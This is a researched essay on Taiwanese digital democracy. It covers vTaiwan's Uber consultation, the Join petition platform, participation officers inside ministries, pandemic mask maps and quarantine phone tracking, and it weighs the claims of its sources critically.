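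The organisers appear more important in the daily record than in that account. By 30 June, two weeks before the public vote, a moderator had entered ten opening statements. They included proposals that Uber drivers should have insurance, that Uber should pay tax where it operated, that its cars should be clearly marked, and that drivers should be able to work for different companies. The eventual terms covered all four subjects. The organisers may have taken these ideas from earlier discussions, and participants could have rejected them. But the poll seems to have contributed more by showing that the ideas had support on both sides than by producing them.

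Moats and Tseng also question the division into two groups. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked the cheap fares, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted insurance and local rules. The display showed two groups slightly before statements turned into a simple argument about whether Uber was good or bad, so it may have hardened positions, though Moats and Tseng do not claim to have proved this. Their own maps use only agree votes, which could make the groups look closer than they were.

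On 27 August 2015 the organisers brought the results to a livestreamed meeting that Tang helped to moderate. Tang counted 1,875 attendees, according to Shareable. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its liability insurance with the transport minister. The taxi drivers' association said it was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on terms acceptable to both. Taiwan Taxi Fleet, the largest operator, promised better service in exchange for prices that could vary with demand.

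The government agreed to ratify the consensus on 23 May 2016, the month the DPP took over from the KMT. Under the new terms, taxis no longer had to be yellow. High-end taxis could take bookings through an app as long as they did not charge less than metered taxis. The apps had to identify the car and driver and show the estimated fare and customer ratings. Operators had to report each ride for tax.

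### What Uber did afterwards

Uber did not immediately comply. In a later archive.tw transcript, Tang says that Airbnb had reached a more detailed agreement with Taiwan but that UberX had not yet kept its promises on tax, registration and insurance. Shareable noted in 2016 that fines for Uber drivers had recently risen. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and returned that April through licensed car-rental companies.

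The transport ministry summed up its policy in 2017 as making Uber pay tax, take out insurance and accept control. Tseng argues that the ministry kept the anti-Uber part of the consensus but ignored the underlying conflicts, and that this evasion led to the protests by Uber and taxi drivers in Taipei in 2018 and 2019. The protests show that the consultation had not settled the dispute. It is less certain that the ministry's choice caused them, since three or four years had passed and both groups had livelihoods at stake either way.

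Uber eventually did much of what the 2015 terms required. Tang says in an archive.tw transcript that Uber is now a fully registered taxi fleet and does not undercut existing meter fares. Established fleets such as Crown Taxi also take bookings through Uber's app, according to another archive.tw transcript. The same law allows people in rural areas, many of them migrant care workers, to form cooperatives that carry paying passengers.

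The state therefore gained a workable rule for a kind of business that had confused regulators in many countries, partly through software that volunteers ran. This increased its capacity to regulate. But getting Uber to obey took older powers that vTaiwan could not supply, above all the power to fine.

### Counting laws and participants

Writers credit vTaiwan with anywhere from half a dozen to 26 laws. The larger number goes back to vTaiwan's website. According to the site in August 2018, the government had used the process in 26 cases, and 80 per cent of them had led to "decisive government action". That would be about 21 cases, and the actions were not necessarily laws. Noveck reported the 26 cases as 26 pieces of national legislation in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, and Yang and Bachmann (2025) repeat the claim in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*.

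The finance ministry had been discussing online alcohol sales with merchants and child-protection groups for about four years without result. In March 2016, about 450 people took up the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they recommended that only a few platforms sell alcohol, that buyers pay by credit card, and that they collect their purchases at convenience stores, where staff could check their age. The government sent parliament a bill in late April. Barry listed the case as a success, but the bill was never reintroduced after the new administration withdrew all pending bills.

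Later accounts repeat the 80 per cent figure with totals of 28 and 30 issues, so writers have probably copied it without counting again. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang counts "half a dozen laws", plus regulations such as the one on Uber. This count of statutes is more believable because Tang has no obvious reason to understate it, though Tang is its only source. A figure of about a dozen laws may come from confusing laws with topics, of which Uber was the twelfth.

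The figure of 200,000 participants has similar problems. MIT Technology Review gives it as the number of people who had taken part in a discussion, and The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, a page by the organisation behind Polis, gives it as the size of the whole undertaking. Participedia gives it as the number of people on vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020, and reports that each Polis discussion drew between 350 and 2,300 people. Even if all thirty issues had drawn 2,300 people each and nobody had joined twice, the total would be only 69,000. Viewers could make up some of the difference, because Barry reports audiences of around 20,000 per issue for the broadcasts of vTaiwan and a related talk show. The 200,000 makes sense as a measure of reach, but far fewer people voted or wrote statements.

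Participants were also self-selected. According to Participedia, they were probably better educated and better off than the average citizen. This matters more in a dispute about taxi drivers' incomes than for a technical rule on company law.

### The comparison with Madrid

Decide Madrid was another platform that came out of a protest movement and ran on open-source software. The city council launched it in 2015, after activists from Spain's 15M protests helped bring a new party to power. Tseng spent about four months inside the council's participation department in 2017 and three months in Taiwan's cabinet office in early 2018, and carried out 35 interviews in Madrid and 25 in Taiwan.

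In Madrid, any registered resident over 16 could submit a proposal, and the council promised a referendum on any that won the support of 1 per cent of the registered population, or 27,662 votes. Residents also decided how to spend part of the city's budget, €60 million in 2016 and €100 million in 2017. The software ranked proposals by number of supporters and showed the top three in a yellow banner. Two of them, one on free transfers between kinds of public transport and one on fines for dog mess, stayed there throughout Tseng's four months of observation. Proposals about the concerns of smaller groups, such as refugees and Romani residents, had little chance of catching up with them.

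Polis should represent minority opinions better, and at first it did. Tseng found that in the first days of the Uber poll, it drew attention to the livelihoods of both kinds of driver, a concern that cut across the argument about legality. But the people who prepared the face-to-face meetings then removed much of what the software's clustering had preserved. One contract worker told Tseng that minority groups' opinions did not go into the presentation. Another moderator showed only the topics the groups had in common.

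Madrid was better at turning ideas into results. Over four years, the council spent €360 million on 132 proposals. When residents voted to buy musical instruments for schools, which the city had no power to fund, officials bought them for public libraries, which lent them to the schools. Noveck gives a much bleaker account, in which only one of 28,000 proposals became policy. The two accounts probably describe different parts of the platform. Residents' budget projects had money set aside, while general proposals first had to reach the threshold for a referendum.

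Both platforms depended on who was in office. A conservative government cut Decide Madrid's funding after winning the 2019 election, and the participatory budget returned only in 2021. In *A comparative analysis of Decide Madrid and vTaiwan*, the doctoral thesis behind the article, Tseng (2020) concludes that how much power such a platform gives citizens changes with the software, the people using it and what officials do with the results.

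### The loss of official support

In July 2016 Taiwan's new premier told ministries that "all substantial national issues should go through a vTaiwan-like process". The government instead confined vTaiwan to the digital economy because, according to MIT Technology Review, people who care about such issues are the most likely to be comfortable with an online tool. Kao thought this was a mistake, and argued that using vTaiwan for the government's pension and labour law reforms, which mattered to far more people, would have given the process some credibility.

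By 2018 politicians from both sides were describing problems with vTaiwan. Jason Hsu, a former activist who had helped to create it and was now an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore it. Hsu had a political interest in saying so, but Karen Yu, a legislator for the ruling party, also said that vTaiwan was not a high priority and had at times nearly ended. Kao warned that if officials kept ignoring vTaiwan's recommendations, people would see it as "openwashing", a show of transparency. A bill due for debate that autumn would have required the government to support open consultation on digital issues, though what "support" meant was undecided.

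Hsu later told the Daily Beast that the platform had not been used for any major decision since 2018, and again said that legislators did not take it seriously because it lacked a mandate. Noveck, who directed the Governance Lab at New York University and had promoted vTaiwan as a model, thought this confirmed a long-held fear that early success had not led to lasting public participation in policymaking. In 2018 Noveck had called the process "far more institutionalized" than its counterparts elsewhere.

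The government also had its own platform, Join, where officials must respond to petitions with enough signatures. Tseng reports that official support for Join left vTaiwan with few resources for new projects. The volunteers had helped teach the government how to consult the public, and they lost influence as it became able to do so without them.

The process also gave society no way to stop the state. A consultation could begin only if a ministry agreed, the ministry could decline to adopt the result, and a new cabinet could discard a finished bill. Participants could publicly embarrass officials who did any of these things, but that works only if enough people are paying attention.

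### The volunteers' reply

In March 2024 a volunteer found that the draft of *Plurality* described "a relative decline of the platform". The draft attributed the decline to the effort vTaiwan required, its narrow scope, and the lack of any mandate for the government to respond. The book was about to go to press, but its text was on a public code-sharing site where anyone could suggest changes. A chat archive published by g0v (2024) records the volunteers' discussion of whether to suggest any.

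One volunteer proposed using a version from a lecture by Weyl, in which vTaiwan had successfully evolved from an outside platform into Join, leaving its own role less clear. Another asked whether that was true. This volunteer remembered the two starting at almost the same time. vTaiwan was made for digital regulation, while Join followed existing petition sites abroad, such as the White House's We the People. Nobody in the exchange denied that activity had fallen, but they disagreed about whether to call this a decline or a success that had moved into government. The second description would have reflected better on everyone involved, including the book's writers.

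The same archive shows that a small group was still active, and the notes of one weekly meeting that month list four people. The group had about NT$640,000 left from a project that OpenAI had funded. This was the first money the community had had of its own, and there were no rules for spending it. The group was also preparing a conference talk in Britain and had drafted a proposal for the government's next open-government plan.

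Two months later, a dispute arose over the same kind of complaint that had led to vTaiwan. Taipei Times (2024) reported that tens of thousands of people gathered outside the legislature the day after President Lai's inauguration, in what became the Bluebird protests. They objected to several bills from the two opposition parties, and to how those parties were rushing them through without proper discussion. vTaiwan's volunteers could ask the public about such bills, but the usual process did not suit them because the opposition majority in parliament controlled the bills, and no ministry could adopt the issue or promise to act on what people said.

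Volunteers used the quieter period to change how they worked. In December 2024 they held a consultation on regulating AI with the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet addresses. On Polis, 104 people voted, and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei. Yang and Bachmann, who helped design the method, describe how it reversed the old practice of showing only common ground. The organisers used the Polis results to find the five statements that divided people most. Participants voted on each statement, heard from people on different sides, and voted again.

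Opinions shifted, though not always towards agreement with the statement. Fifty-three per cent of participants changed their answer on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and the average moved from −0.03 (almost neutral) to −0.34 (slightly against) on a scale of −2 to 2. The average on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69. There were only 44 participants, and they had chosen to come, so these results are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Yang and Bachmann acknowledge that the live display of votes may also have encouraged people to follow the crowd.

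Their study pairs the workshop with Kultur Komitee, a citizens' committee in the Swiss city of Winterthur that distributes money for the arts. Organisers invited 300 randomly selected residents, and 37 accepted. In 2024 the committee had CHF 381,500 to give away and used an algorithm called the Method of Equal Shares to allocate half. The method gives every voter an equal share of the money, which can go only to projects that voter supports, so a large bloc cannot spend everyone's share.

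The members distributed the rest in two rounds of discussion, first in groups of people who had voted alike and then in mixed groups. Of the 17 projects they chose this way, seven would have won on votes alone, seven were chosen mainly because of the like-minded groups, and only three mainly because of the mixed ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people with unusual preferences benefit from developing their case together before discussing it with everyone else. vTaiwan's moderators had excluded such preferences from the Uber meeting.

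The Swiss committee also had something that vTaiwan lacked even in 2015. Once its members had decided, 35 arts projects received the money.

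## Join and the participation officers inside ministries

The government launched its own participation platform, Join, on 10 February 2015, nine days after vTaiwan opened its first consultation. The National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency, built the site. The demand for it came out of the Sunflower occupation. At public conferences on trade and governance that the cabinet held in the summer of 2014, participants asked for a permanent website where citizens could discuss policy and file petitions.

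Officials borrowed much of the design from abroad. Lin's 2023 master's thesis at National Taiwan University, *A Study of Advocacy Groups' Motivation, Strategy, Self-Assessment to E-petitions*, traces the petition page to the White House's We the People. The practice of pausing petitions during national elections came from the British Parliament's site. Taiwan's rule removed officials' choice over which petitions to answer, a weakness of the American model. *Howard's Slide Text in SoCP*, the text of a presentation on online participation, explains that the White House and the departments made that choice themselves. By May 2015 they had answered 275 out of roughly 410,000 petitions.

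### The petition rule

Any Taiwanese national can file a proposal with the central government on Join. The proposer registers with a name, a mobile number and an email address, and staff have three working days to check that the subject falls within the cabinet's responsibilities. The proposer then has 60 days to collect 5,000 signatures. If the proposal reaches that number, the responsible agency must publish a reply within two months, or within four if it explains the delay. The agency does not have to adopt the proposal, and signatures on Join do not have the legal force of a referendum.

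Five thousand people are about 0.02 per cent of Taiwan's population. *Trailblazers of Digital Participation*, a short 2022 assessment by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, considers this threshold too low because a small group of like-minded people can reach it. It points out that a petition in Latvia needs 10,000 signatures, though Latvia has less than a tenth of Taiwan's population.

But the low threshold also lets people raise subjects that officials would rather avoid. Chin (2017) reported in October that a petition to move Taiwan from China's time zone to that of Japan and South Korea had enough signatures to require a reply by 19 December. In an archive.tw transcript, Audrey Tang says that more than 8,000 people signed it and that another 8,000 signed a rival petition to keep the current time zone. In 2022 a petition to abolish the law on relations with Hong Kong and Macau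 passed the threshold, according to Taipei Times, so the council that handles policy towards China had to respond. Two petitions for a shorter working week also passed it in 2023. A ministry could keep a subject off vTaiwan's agenda by declining to discuss it, but it can't do that on Join once 5,000 people have signed a petition.

The threshold still stops nearly everything. By June 2022 people had filed 13,853 proposals, and 289 had gathered enough signatures. Lin gives a fuller count for 1 January 2023:

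| What had happened to the proposal | Number |
|---|---|
| It failed the initial check | 6,155 |
| It fell short of 5,000 signatures | 7,051 |
| Its proposer withdrew it | 1,205 |
| Administrators withdrew it | 3 |
| It was still collecting signatures | 213 |
| It passed the threshold | 307 |

These add up to 14,934 proposals, of which about 2 per cent obliged an agency to answer. About 41 per cent failed the check and never reached the public. Many of these may have been duplicates or complaints about matters outside the cabinet's control, but much still depends on a step that few descriptions of Join mention. The withdrawals are less worrying, because proposers cannot edit a petition once it is online, so some withdraw it and file a corrected version.

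Besides hosting petitions, Join publishes draft regulations for comment, tracks the progress of major government projects, hosts votes on local budgets and forwards letters to ministers. By September 2020 it had published 4,631 drafts of laws and regulations. But in the National Development Council's *109 年公共政策網路參與平臺公民參與情形調查報告* (2020), a survey of people who had recently logged in, 91.6 per cent had come to sign a petition on their latest visit, and only 14.8 per cent had ever used the consultation section.

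The number of people who take part in Join in a given half-year is far smaller than its claimed lifetime reach of half the population. The council counted 149,717 email addresses that had logged in between March and August 2020, which is well under 1 per cent of the population, though anyone can read the site without logging in. Participants are also unusually well educated. Three-quarters of the survey's respondents had a university degree, compared with 45.5 per cent of Taiwan's internet users. But 55 per cent of respondents had never used another participation website, so Join does bring in people whom volunteers' projects had not reached.

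### An officer in every ministry

Join soon produced petitions that ministries were poorly equipped to handle. *The Missing Half of Open Government* (Berman, Lin and Griffin, 2025) describes the problems, drawing on a published discussion between Tang and a director at the National Development Council. The people who could run a meeting, record it or translate official language worked in different units. Most could spare only a fraction of their time, and those who learned something from one petition had often moved on before the next. Many petitions also needed action from several ministries, which had no regular way of working on them together. The council was reorganising and could not create new posts.

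Tang, by then a minister, responded through the Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS), a policy lab inside the cabinet office. Ministries already had officers who dealt with the legislature, and PDIS proposed a similar role for dealing with the public, the participation officer. The premier, Lin Chuan, approved the idea in November 2016 and told every agency to appoint at least one participation officer. The network covered 32 ministries and involved no new hires. PDIS looked for civil servants who already worked across departmental lines. A call on a popular online forum for civil servants to act as "participation agents" had drawn many volunteers.

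This account is partly an insider's description of PDIS's work, because co-author Shu Yang Lin co-founded the lab. It also builds on a 2021 Stanford thesis by Yu-Tang Hsiao, who argued that writing on open government treats the state as a single body and leaves out how its offices communicate with each other. A network of officials might therefore matter as much as a website, since a citizen who wants a simpler permit may need agreement from four offices that don't have to listen to each other.

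In a 2025 interview with Richard Haddock, a doctoral researcher in public administration, Tang named Peggy Lo, a civil servant at the health ministry, as the model for the participation officer role. According to Tang, Lo handled the first citizens' petition on Join, which asked the national health insurance to cover an expensive cancer drug, and brought the parties together using a method adapted from vTaiwan. Tang says the process sped up coverage but gives no dates, so it is hard to judge how much sooner patients benefited.

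Tang also gave Haddock a practical reason why officials cooperated. Career civil servants will accept a new practice only if it saves time without exposing their minister to more risk, or reduces that risk without taking more time. Officials also benefited from the network because they could put forward problems of their own.

### How the network chose and discussed cases

Every month, the council's participation officers and PDIS drew up a shortlist of petitions, and officers from all the ministries voted on which deserved a full-day collaborative meeting. A separate quarterly meeting brought together deputy ministers and chief information officers. Berman and colleagues say the monthly vote selected three or four petitions on average, but Tang told Haddock there were two cases a month, one the officers picked from the petitions and one ministers put forward. Berman and colleagues' count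 of 80 collaborative meetings by December 2020 is closer to Tang's figure, because it works out to fewer than two a month even if all of them took place after the premier approved the network.

Officials must answer every petition that passes the signature threshold, but they decide which ones get a meeting. The same count includes 210 petitions that had passed by September 2020. Even if each of the 80 meetings had concerned a different petition, more than three-fifths of the petitions would have received only a written reply or a smaller discussion. The actual share was higher, because some meetings concerned proposals from ministries and some petitions took several meetings.

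Each meeting took one to three months to prepare. The responsible officer interviewed the petitioner to find out what the complaint was really about, spoke to others with a stake in it, and gathered the relevant laws and data. Preliminary meetings settled the agenda and introduced newcomers to the process. The main meeting usually took place in an ordinary room at the ministry. Participants gave presentations in the morning and worked in small groups after lunch.

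PDIS trained the officers in design methods. One method has participants describe a fictional user and follow that person through a service step by step, marking where things go wrong. Another orders the questions so that people first establish the facts, then say how they feel about them, consider what the facts mean, and finally discuss what to do. People who were reluctant to speak could send anonymous questions through an app. g0v volunteers helped broadcast and transcribe the meetings. The transcripts protected participants from later claims that they had agreed to the outcome merely by turning up. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that live video gives some people a reason to perform for the audience.

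### From an angry petition to new tax software

During the 2017 tax season, a user interface designer filed a petition titled "We have an explosively user-hostile tax reporting system." The software was full of jargon, and people often discovered halfway through that they needed more documents. The finance ministry's participation officer took the complaint to the monthly meeting, and the network took it on.

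The first collaborative meeting identified what was wrong with the software. Three more followed over the next four months, with taxpayers, officials, designers and the ministry's IT contractors. They cut screens out of paper and rearranged them until the order made sense. Volunteer designers and engineers turned the paper version into an interactive one, and the ministry passed the final design to the contractor that was rebuilding the system. The new version went online just before the 2018 tax season.

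A poll by the company Trade-Van found that 77 per cent of people who filed online after the redesign could finish within 20 minutes. Berman and colleagues say the redesign cut the time from hours to minutes, but they give no comparable figure for the old software. Still, the outcome is more concrete than most in the record. A citizen complained in public, officials invited people like that citizen into the ministry, and a year later everyone who filed online was using the redesigned software.

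The network suited the tax software case because everyone involved wanted the software to work well. The designer knew how to fix a screen, the contractor knew the system and the ministry had the authority to change it, so the meetings mostly had to bring them together. Berman and colleagues think the model works best on problems that are not heavily disputed or that no single office owns. Their other examples fit this description. In 2019 the interior ministry asked for help with permits for climbing Taiwan's high mountains, which hikers had to request on several unconnected websites. The solution was a single application system linked to the existing ones, and PDIS's student interns built and tested the early versions.

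One petition asked for a ban on single-use utensils. The petitioner turned out to be a 16-year-old who had written it for a civics class. At the meeting, manufacturers explained that they had started making disposable utensils to stop the spread of hepatitis B, and that they were looking for new materials because the disease had become less of a threat. From July 2019 the environment agency barred 8,000 establishments, including schools, department stores and fast-food chains, from giving plastic straws to customers who ate in. This removed an estimated 100 million straws a year, but it was much narrower than the ban the petition had requested.

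In all these cases the government got better at a particular task, and it learned partly from outsiders. The state's technical capacity rose, though less than a network of 32 ministries might suggest. Officers did the work on top of their existing duties, and volunteers and interns did some of the design work that a ministry would otherwise have had to pay for.

### What agencies say in reply

Accounts of the replies disagree sharply. Bertelsmann Stiftung found that they "tend to be thorough and genuine", and praised the officers for making participation part of the administration. Its main criticism was that people sign and comment on petitions but seldom discuss the proposals in depth. As an example of success, it cited a petition by a group of businesswomen on menstrual cups. Taiwan had banned the cups for several years, then allowed only certain foreign versions, sold only in physical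 shops. The women collected 6,100 signatures in two weeks, compared other countries' laws and questioned the official definition of a medical device. The authorities approved the proposal in March 2017.

The advocacy groups Lin interviewed for the thesis gave a very different account. They were behind seven petitions that passed the threshold in 2020 and 2021, on subjects such as social welfare, the environment and gender. All of them thought the agency had missed their point or given an inadequate answer. Most replies cited the existing law or policy, and some came with the minutes of a meeting. In one case, officials telephoned the petitioner to clarify the request and then announced no further steps. The groups could not find out why some petitions led to a meeting and others only to a call or an email.

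Lin also reviews other research with similar findings. In a 2018 thesis, Cheng found that agencies had rejected most petitions that passed the threshold. Chen found in 2019 that when a petition involved several agencies, they were more likely to ask outsiders for their views and gave fuller answers, though in more bureaucratic language. An official can meet the obligation to respond by sending a paragraph of regulations on time because, as Chang noted in another 2018 thesis, nothing in the system holds an agency responsible for the quality of its reply.

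The two pictures are easier to reconcile given who was asking. Most of Lin's groups had turned to Join after years of failed lobbying, so the government had already resisted their requests. The women who wanted menstrual cups and the designer who wanted better software were asking for things officials could easily grant. Lin also spoke to only eight people or teams, because most of those invited never answered. Even so, one would expect a high rejection rate from a system that compels agencies to respond to difficult requests but leaves the decision with them.

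Lin's interviewees saw some use in the platform. It was free and guaranteed a reply, which mattered to small groups that had struggled to get one. One campaigner used the petition as evidence abroad, because foreign critics trusted a page on a government website. Another said a petition was extremely unlikely to change the law but could still show officials that the demand had public support. An environmental group said its opponents did not need Join, because they had direct access to legislators and senior officials and preferred to leave no record.

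The groups most disliked that a petitioner who persuades 5,000 people to sign on Join cannot contact any of them afterwards, because only the government has their contact details. A campaign that gathered signatures on paper or on its own website would have a list of supporters whom it could ask to write letters, give money or come to a demonstration. There are good reasons to protect signatories' privacy, but it means a group can win a petition and be hardly any stronger for the next dispute. Some groups also had trouble registering, including a small welfare group that could not easily open an account because it had only a landline.

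Some disappointed groups tried other routes. One campaigner ran for public office, a large welfare organisation built its own petition platform, and an environmental group began seeking help from international organisations. These are signs that society can still organise outside official channels, though these groups did so because the official channel had failed.

Users in the National Development Council's survey were more positive. About 51 per cent believed that Join influenced policy, and 28 per cent said that using it had raised their trust in the government, while 204 people, about 12 per cent, gave reasons why their trust had fallen. But only 4.3 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and people who thought the site a waste of time were probably less likely to reply. Most respondents had also signed petitions, whereas Lin interviewed people who had organised them and then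 read the government's response closely.

### Whether the routine survived

In the Haddock and Tang interview, Tang distinguished work that belongs to a minister from work that belongs to an institution. As a minister without a ministry, Tang had no budget and ran everything as a project, and such projects often fade when someone else takes over.

The petition rule has survived a change of ruling party and Tang's departure. The KMT launched Join in 2015, and it continued after the DPP took office the next year, even as the new cabinet dropped the bill on alcohol sales that vTaiwan had produced. Tang moved to the new digital ministry in August 2022, but agencies still had deadlines for answering petitions in 2023, which Taipei Times reported as 26 June and 2 July for those on working hours. People were still petitioning in 2025, the year after Tang left the digital ministry. vTaiwan's volunteers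 never had a guarantee like this, and it is the best argument for letting the state run a participation platform, because an official duty, even one performed grudgingly, can outlast a practice that depends on an enthusiastic minister.

The evidence on the participation officers is thinner. Tang told Haddock that the network "stayed strong" after the pandemic, citing as proof that ministries no longer resist open data, that participation is now part of each ministry's culture, and that all ministers have endorsed the national action plan for open government. None of this shows that officers still vote every month or hold collaborative meetings. The July 2025 study by Berman and colleagues describes the network in the present tense, but its count of meetings stops in December 2020.

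The government released its first open-government action plan in January 2021. The *Taiwan Initial Results Report* (2022), an outside review, examined how the plan was designed and what ministries had done in its first year, but left the analysis of results until 2025. In 2025, civic-hacker volunteers held five training camps for the public sector and a workshop with the officers responsible for the plan's commitments, according to g0v (2025). Volunteers are therefore still supplying skills that the participation officer network was supposed to build inside the government.

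Another remark by Tang weakens the case for a lasting routine. Tang said the network met hardly any resistance in its early years because the government's approval rating had fallen to around 30 per cent and it needed to communicate better with the public. When approval was high during the pandemic, the participation officers spent less time deliberating with citizens and more time communicating official information. Tang considers this appropriate, since a trusted government has less need to repair its relationship with the public. Under the Red Queen theory, however, the shift is a problem. A popular government can be wrong and can ignore critics with little political risk, so this is when society most needs a channel that officials cannot turn into a public information service.

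The network's origins also complicate the theory. The Sunflower protesters and g0v put pressure on the cabinet and supplied many of its methods. But Tang told Haddock that many people who led discussions during the occupation had learned to do so a decade earlier, in a government youth programme that Cheng Li-chun, now vice-premier, had set up. If that is right, the state helped train the people who later pushed it to listen. Each side would then have added to the other's capacity, but much of this came from teaching and cooperation, with less rivalry than the theory describes.

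### The fee on Bluetooth devices

In early February 2025 the National Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, announced a fee of NT$750 for examining up to two wireless devices bought online and imported by mail. The rule covered ordinary products such as Bluetooth headphones and drew an immediate backlash. The commission said the fee would protect the quality of wireless communications (Taipei Times, 2025).

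The commission suspended the fee within days, on 10 February, and on 14 February it got the finance ministry's consent to stop collecting it for a year. People who had already paid could get a refund, according to *750 之亂正式落幕,NCC 宣布停收射頻功能 3C 產品審查費*, an article on a Taiwanese technology site.

Tang says that some petitions on Join, including the one against this fee and others on protecting children, have drawn hundreds of thousands of signatures, and that in earlier years thousands had seemed a lot. Tang gives no count for any single petition. If the figure is right, petitions on Join can now attract far more than the 5,000 signatures the rule requires.

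The commission wanted the fee but gave it up for at least a year, so society did stop the state on a small matter. The duty to reply probably contributed little, since according to Tang the commission answered the petition in three days, when the rule would have let it wait two months and then say no.

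## Pandemic data: mask maps and phone tracking

Taiwan confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 21 January 2020, and people rushed to buy face masks. Taiwan's factories were making 1.88 million a day for a population of 23.6 million. By the end of the month the government had banned exports and requisitioned everything the factories produced. From 1 February it sold masks through convenience stores and drugstores at NT$8 each, with a limit of three per person per day, though buyers could get around the limit by visiting several shops. According to *Evolving public behavior and attitudes towards COVID-19 and face masks in Taiwan*, people kept complaining online that they could not find any masks.

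### A volunteer's map and the government's data

Howard Wu, a software engineer in Tainan, watched one customer after another queue for masks that had already sold out. Wu (2023), in *The engineer who used Maps to help during a mask shortage*, describes building a map on top of Google Maps with other local developers. Shoppers reported stock, and the map marked shops that had masks in green and shops that had run out in red. Writing on Google's own blog, Wu says the map had 20 million views in its first three months. Far fewer people must have used it, since a shopper might check it several times a day.

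In an archive.tw transcript, Audrey Tang recalls showing the map to Premier Su Tseng-chang at a cabinet meeting the next day, probably a Monday. Su immediately compared it to a navigation app that marks congested roads in red.

Rationing began that Thursday, 6 February. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain the rules in *Strategies for supplying face masks to the population of Taiwan*. The government sent masks to 6,505 pharmacies and public health centres. Anyone who showed a national health insurance card could buy two a week at NT$5 each, or four for a child. People whose card number ended in an odd digit could buy on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and those with an even digit on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. Everyone could buy on Sundays, according to *The pharmaceutical practice of mask distribution by pharmacists in Taiwan's community pharmacies*.

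The card made this possible because the insurance scheme covers 99 per cent of the population and its pharmacies were already connected to a secure network. The insurer added a stock-control system to that network, and the system went online the same day, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Digital Minister Audrey Tang gathered private sectors to use the open data*. The insurer also released the pharmacies' stock figures in a form that any program could fetch automatically, so Wu's map could show official figures as well as shoppers' reports.

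At nine that morning Tang announced a website that collected the maps and apps. It soon listed more than 100, according to DIGI+ Taiwan's *Taiwan platform includes over 100 apps showing mask availability in stores*. *Where to buy face masks?* (Yuan, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) reports 134 by 15 March, a count that came from Tang's office, the Public Digital Innovation Space. The count does not show how many people used each app.

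A participant called chihao says, in written answers to a WIRED journalist that g0v published, that the government moved sales to pharmacies and released the data after Wu's map had attracted attention. The order of events is right, but shoppers' complaints had also put pressure on the government, and the insurance card had existed since 2004, so the map explains the open data better than it explains the rationing.

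### Wrong numbers and unfair distances

The first version crashed within hours under hundreds of thousands of requests, and the government then paid for more computing power, according to *How Civic Technology Can Help Stop a Pandemic*, a March 2020 essay in Foreign Affairs.

The official stock figures were sometimes wrong too. Jarvis Lin, who wrote an Android app, told WIRED that users could report the correct number and that the app displayed their reports. When a pharmacy's details were wrong, Lin corrected them in a dataset kept by another volunteer, Kiang, so that every developer who used it got the correction. Lin had switched to Kiang's data because it was more complete than the government's and its server handled heavy traffic better.

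*Mask maps in action* (Chen, 2023), a master's thesis based on interviews and g0v's records, describes disputes over maps that did not match what pharmacies were doing. Some pharmacies handed out numbered tickets, so a map could still show masks in stock after they had all been promised to ticket-holders.

The maps also exposed a flaw in the distribution of masks. Officials had judged access by distance, but a rural resident may need far longer than a city resident to travel the same distance. Tang says in another archive.tw transcript that when a legislator challenged the health minister over this, the minister replied, "OK legislator, teach us." According to Tang, the government changed the distribution the next day and brought in convenience stores and advance orders. Liu and colleagues date the start of online ordering to 12 March, five weeks after rationing began. From 9 April people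 could also order at kiosks in convenience stores, which helped older people who did not use the internet.

Liu and colleagues, who include staff of Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, used purchase records to test how fairly masks were distributed. After the first month, each age group's share of buyers was close to its share of the population, though online orders alone were much less evenly spread. Average supply rose from half a mask per person in the first week to 5.1 in the week of 9 April. That peak is a little misleading because the ration had just changed to nine masks a fortnight. The average purchase that week was nine masks, as many people collected two weeks' supply at once.

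The study does not separate the effect of the maps from that of the ration, the low price and the growing supply. Supply must have mattered most. Factories increased production from about 2 million masks a day in late January to 10 million in late February, according to *The Effect of a Name-Based Mask Rationing Plan in Taiwan*. The maps saved people wasted journeys but did not add to the supply. Chen found that use of the maps declined as masks became plentiful and people lost interest, and the maps closed after a little more than two years.

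### Why the maps appeared so quickly

Tang attributes the speed to earlier work on pollution. Volunteers had built AirBox, a network that displayed air-quality readings on a map, because people did not trust measurements from other sources. Others adapted the software for water quality. Tang said in an interview with Haddock that when masks ran short, developers repurposed the same software overnight, with help from the volunteers behind OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world.

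This probably explains the rush of apps after 6 February better than it explains Wu's original map, because Wu used Google Maps and does not mention AirBox. Chihao's broader explanation is that volunteers had already built information sites after earthquakes and explosions, and were used to producing data when none existed, as they had with campaign accounts. Kiang's map also relied on pharmacy locations that other g0v participants had compiled. Taiwan had experienced volunteers and reusable parts because people had started organising before the virus arrived.

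The state supplied the health insurance card, the pharmacy network and the data on mask stocks, and volunteers built the first map and made many of the repairs. Each made the other's work more useful, and while the data stayed open, anyone could build on it without permission. Both the state and the volunteers gained technical capacity for a time, without either challenging the other.

### The electronic fence

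The government also tracked the phones of people in quarantine. The National Communications Commission set up this "electronic fence" with Taiwan's five main mobile companies, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Country Spotlight* (2020). Taipei Times reported in March 2020 that Jyan Hong-wei, head of the cabinet's Department of Cyber Security, led the work with the companies.

The companies estimated each phone's position using its distance and direction from nearby masts, as Jyan explained in Quartz's *Taiwan phone tracking system monitors 55000 under coronavirus quarantine*. This is less precise than satellite positioning, and Jyan presented that as a privacy advantage in Taiwan News' *Taiwan's digital fence technologies*. If someone left home or switched off the phone, the system sent warnings to that person, the local civil and health offices and the police. Officers who responded could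 see the person's name, phone number and address, according to Freedom House's *Taiwan*.

Less than an hour after a quarantined student's phone battery ran out, the student had received calls from four local offices and a text message threatening arrest, and two police officers were at the door. Privacy International's *Taiwan operates comprehensive quarantine surveillance* takes the case from a BBC report. The phone-tracking fence covered about 6,000 people at the time and 55,000 by the start of April.

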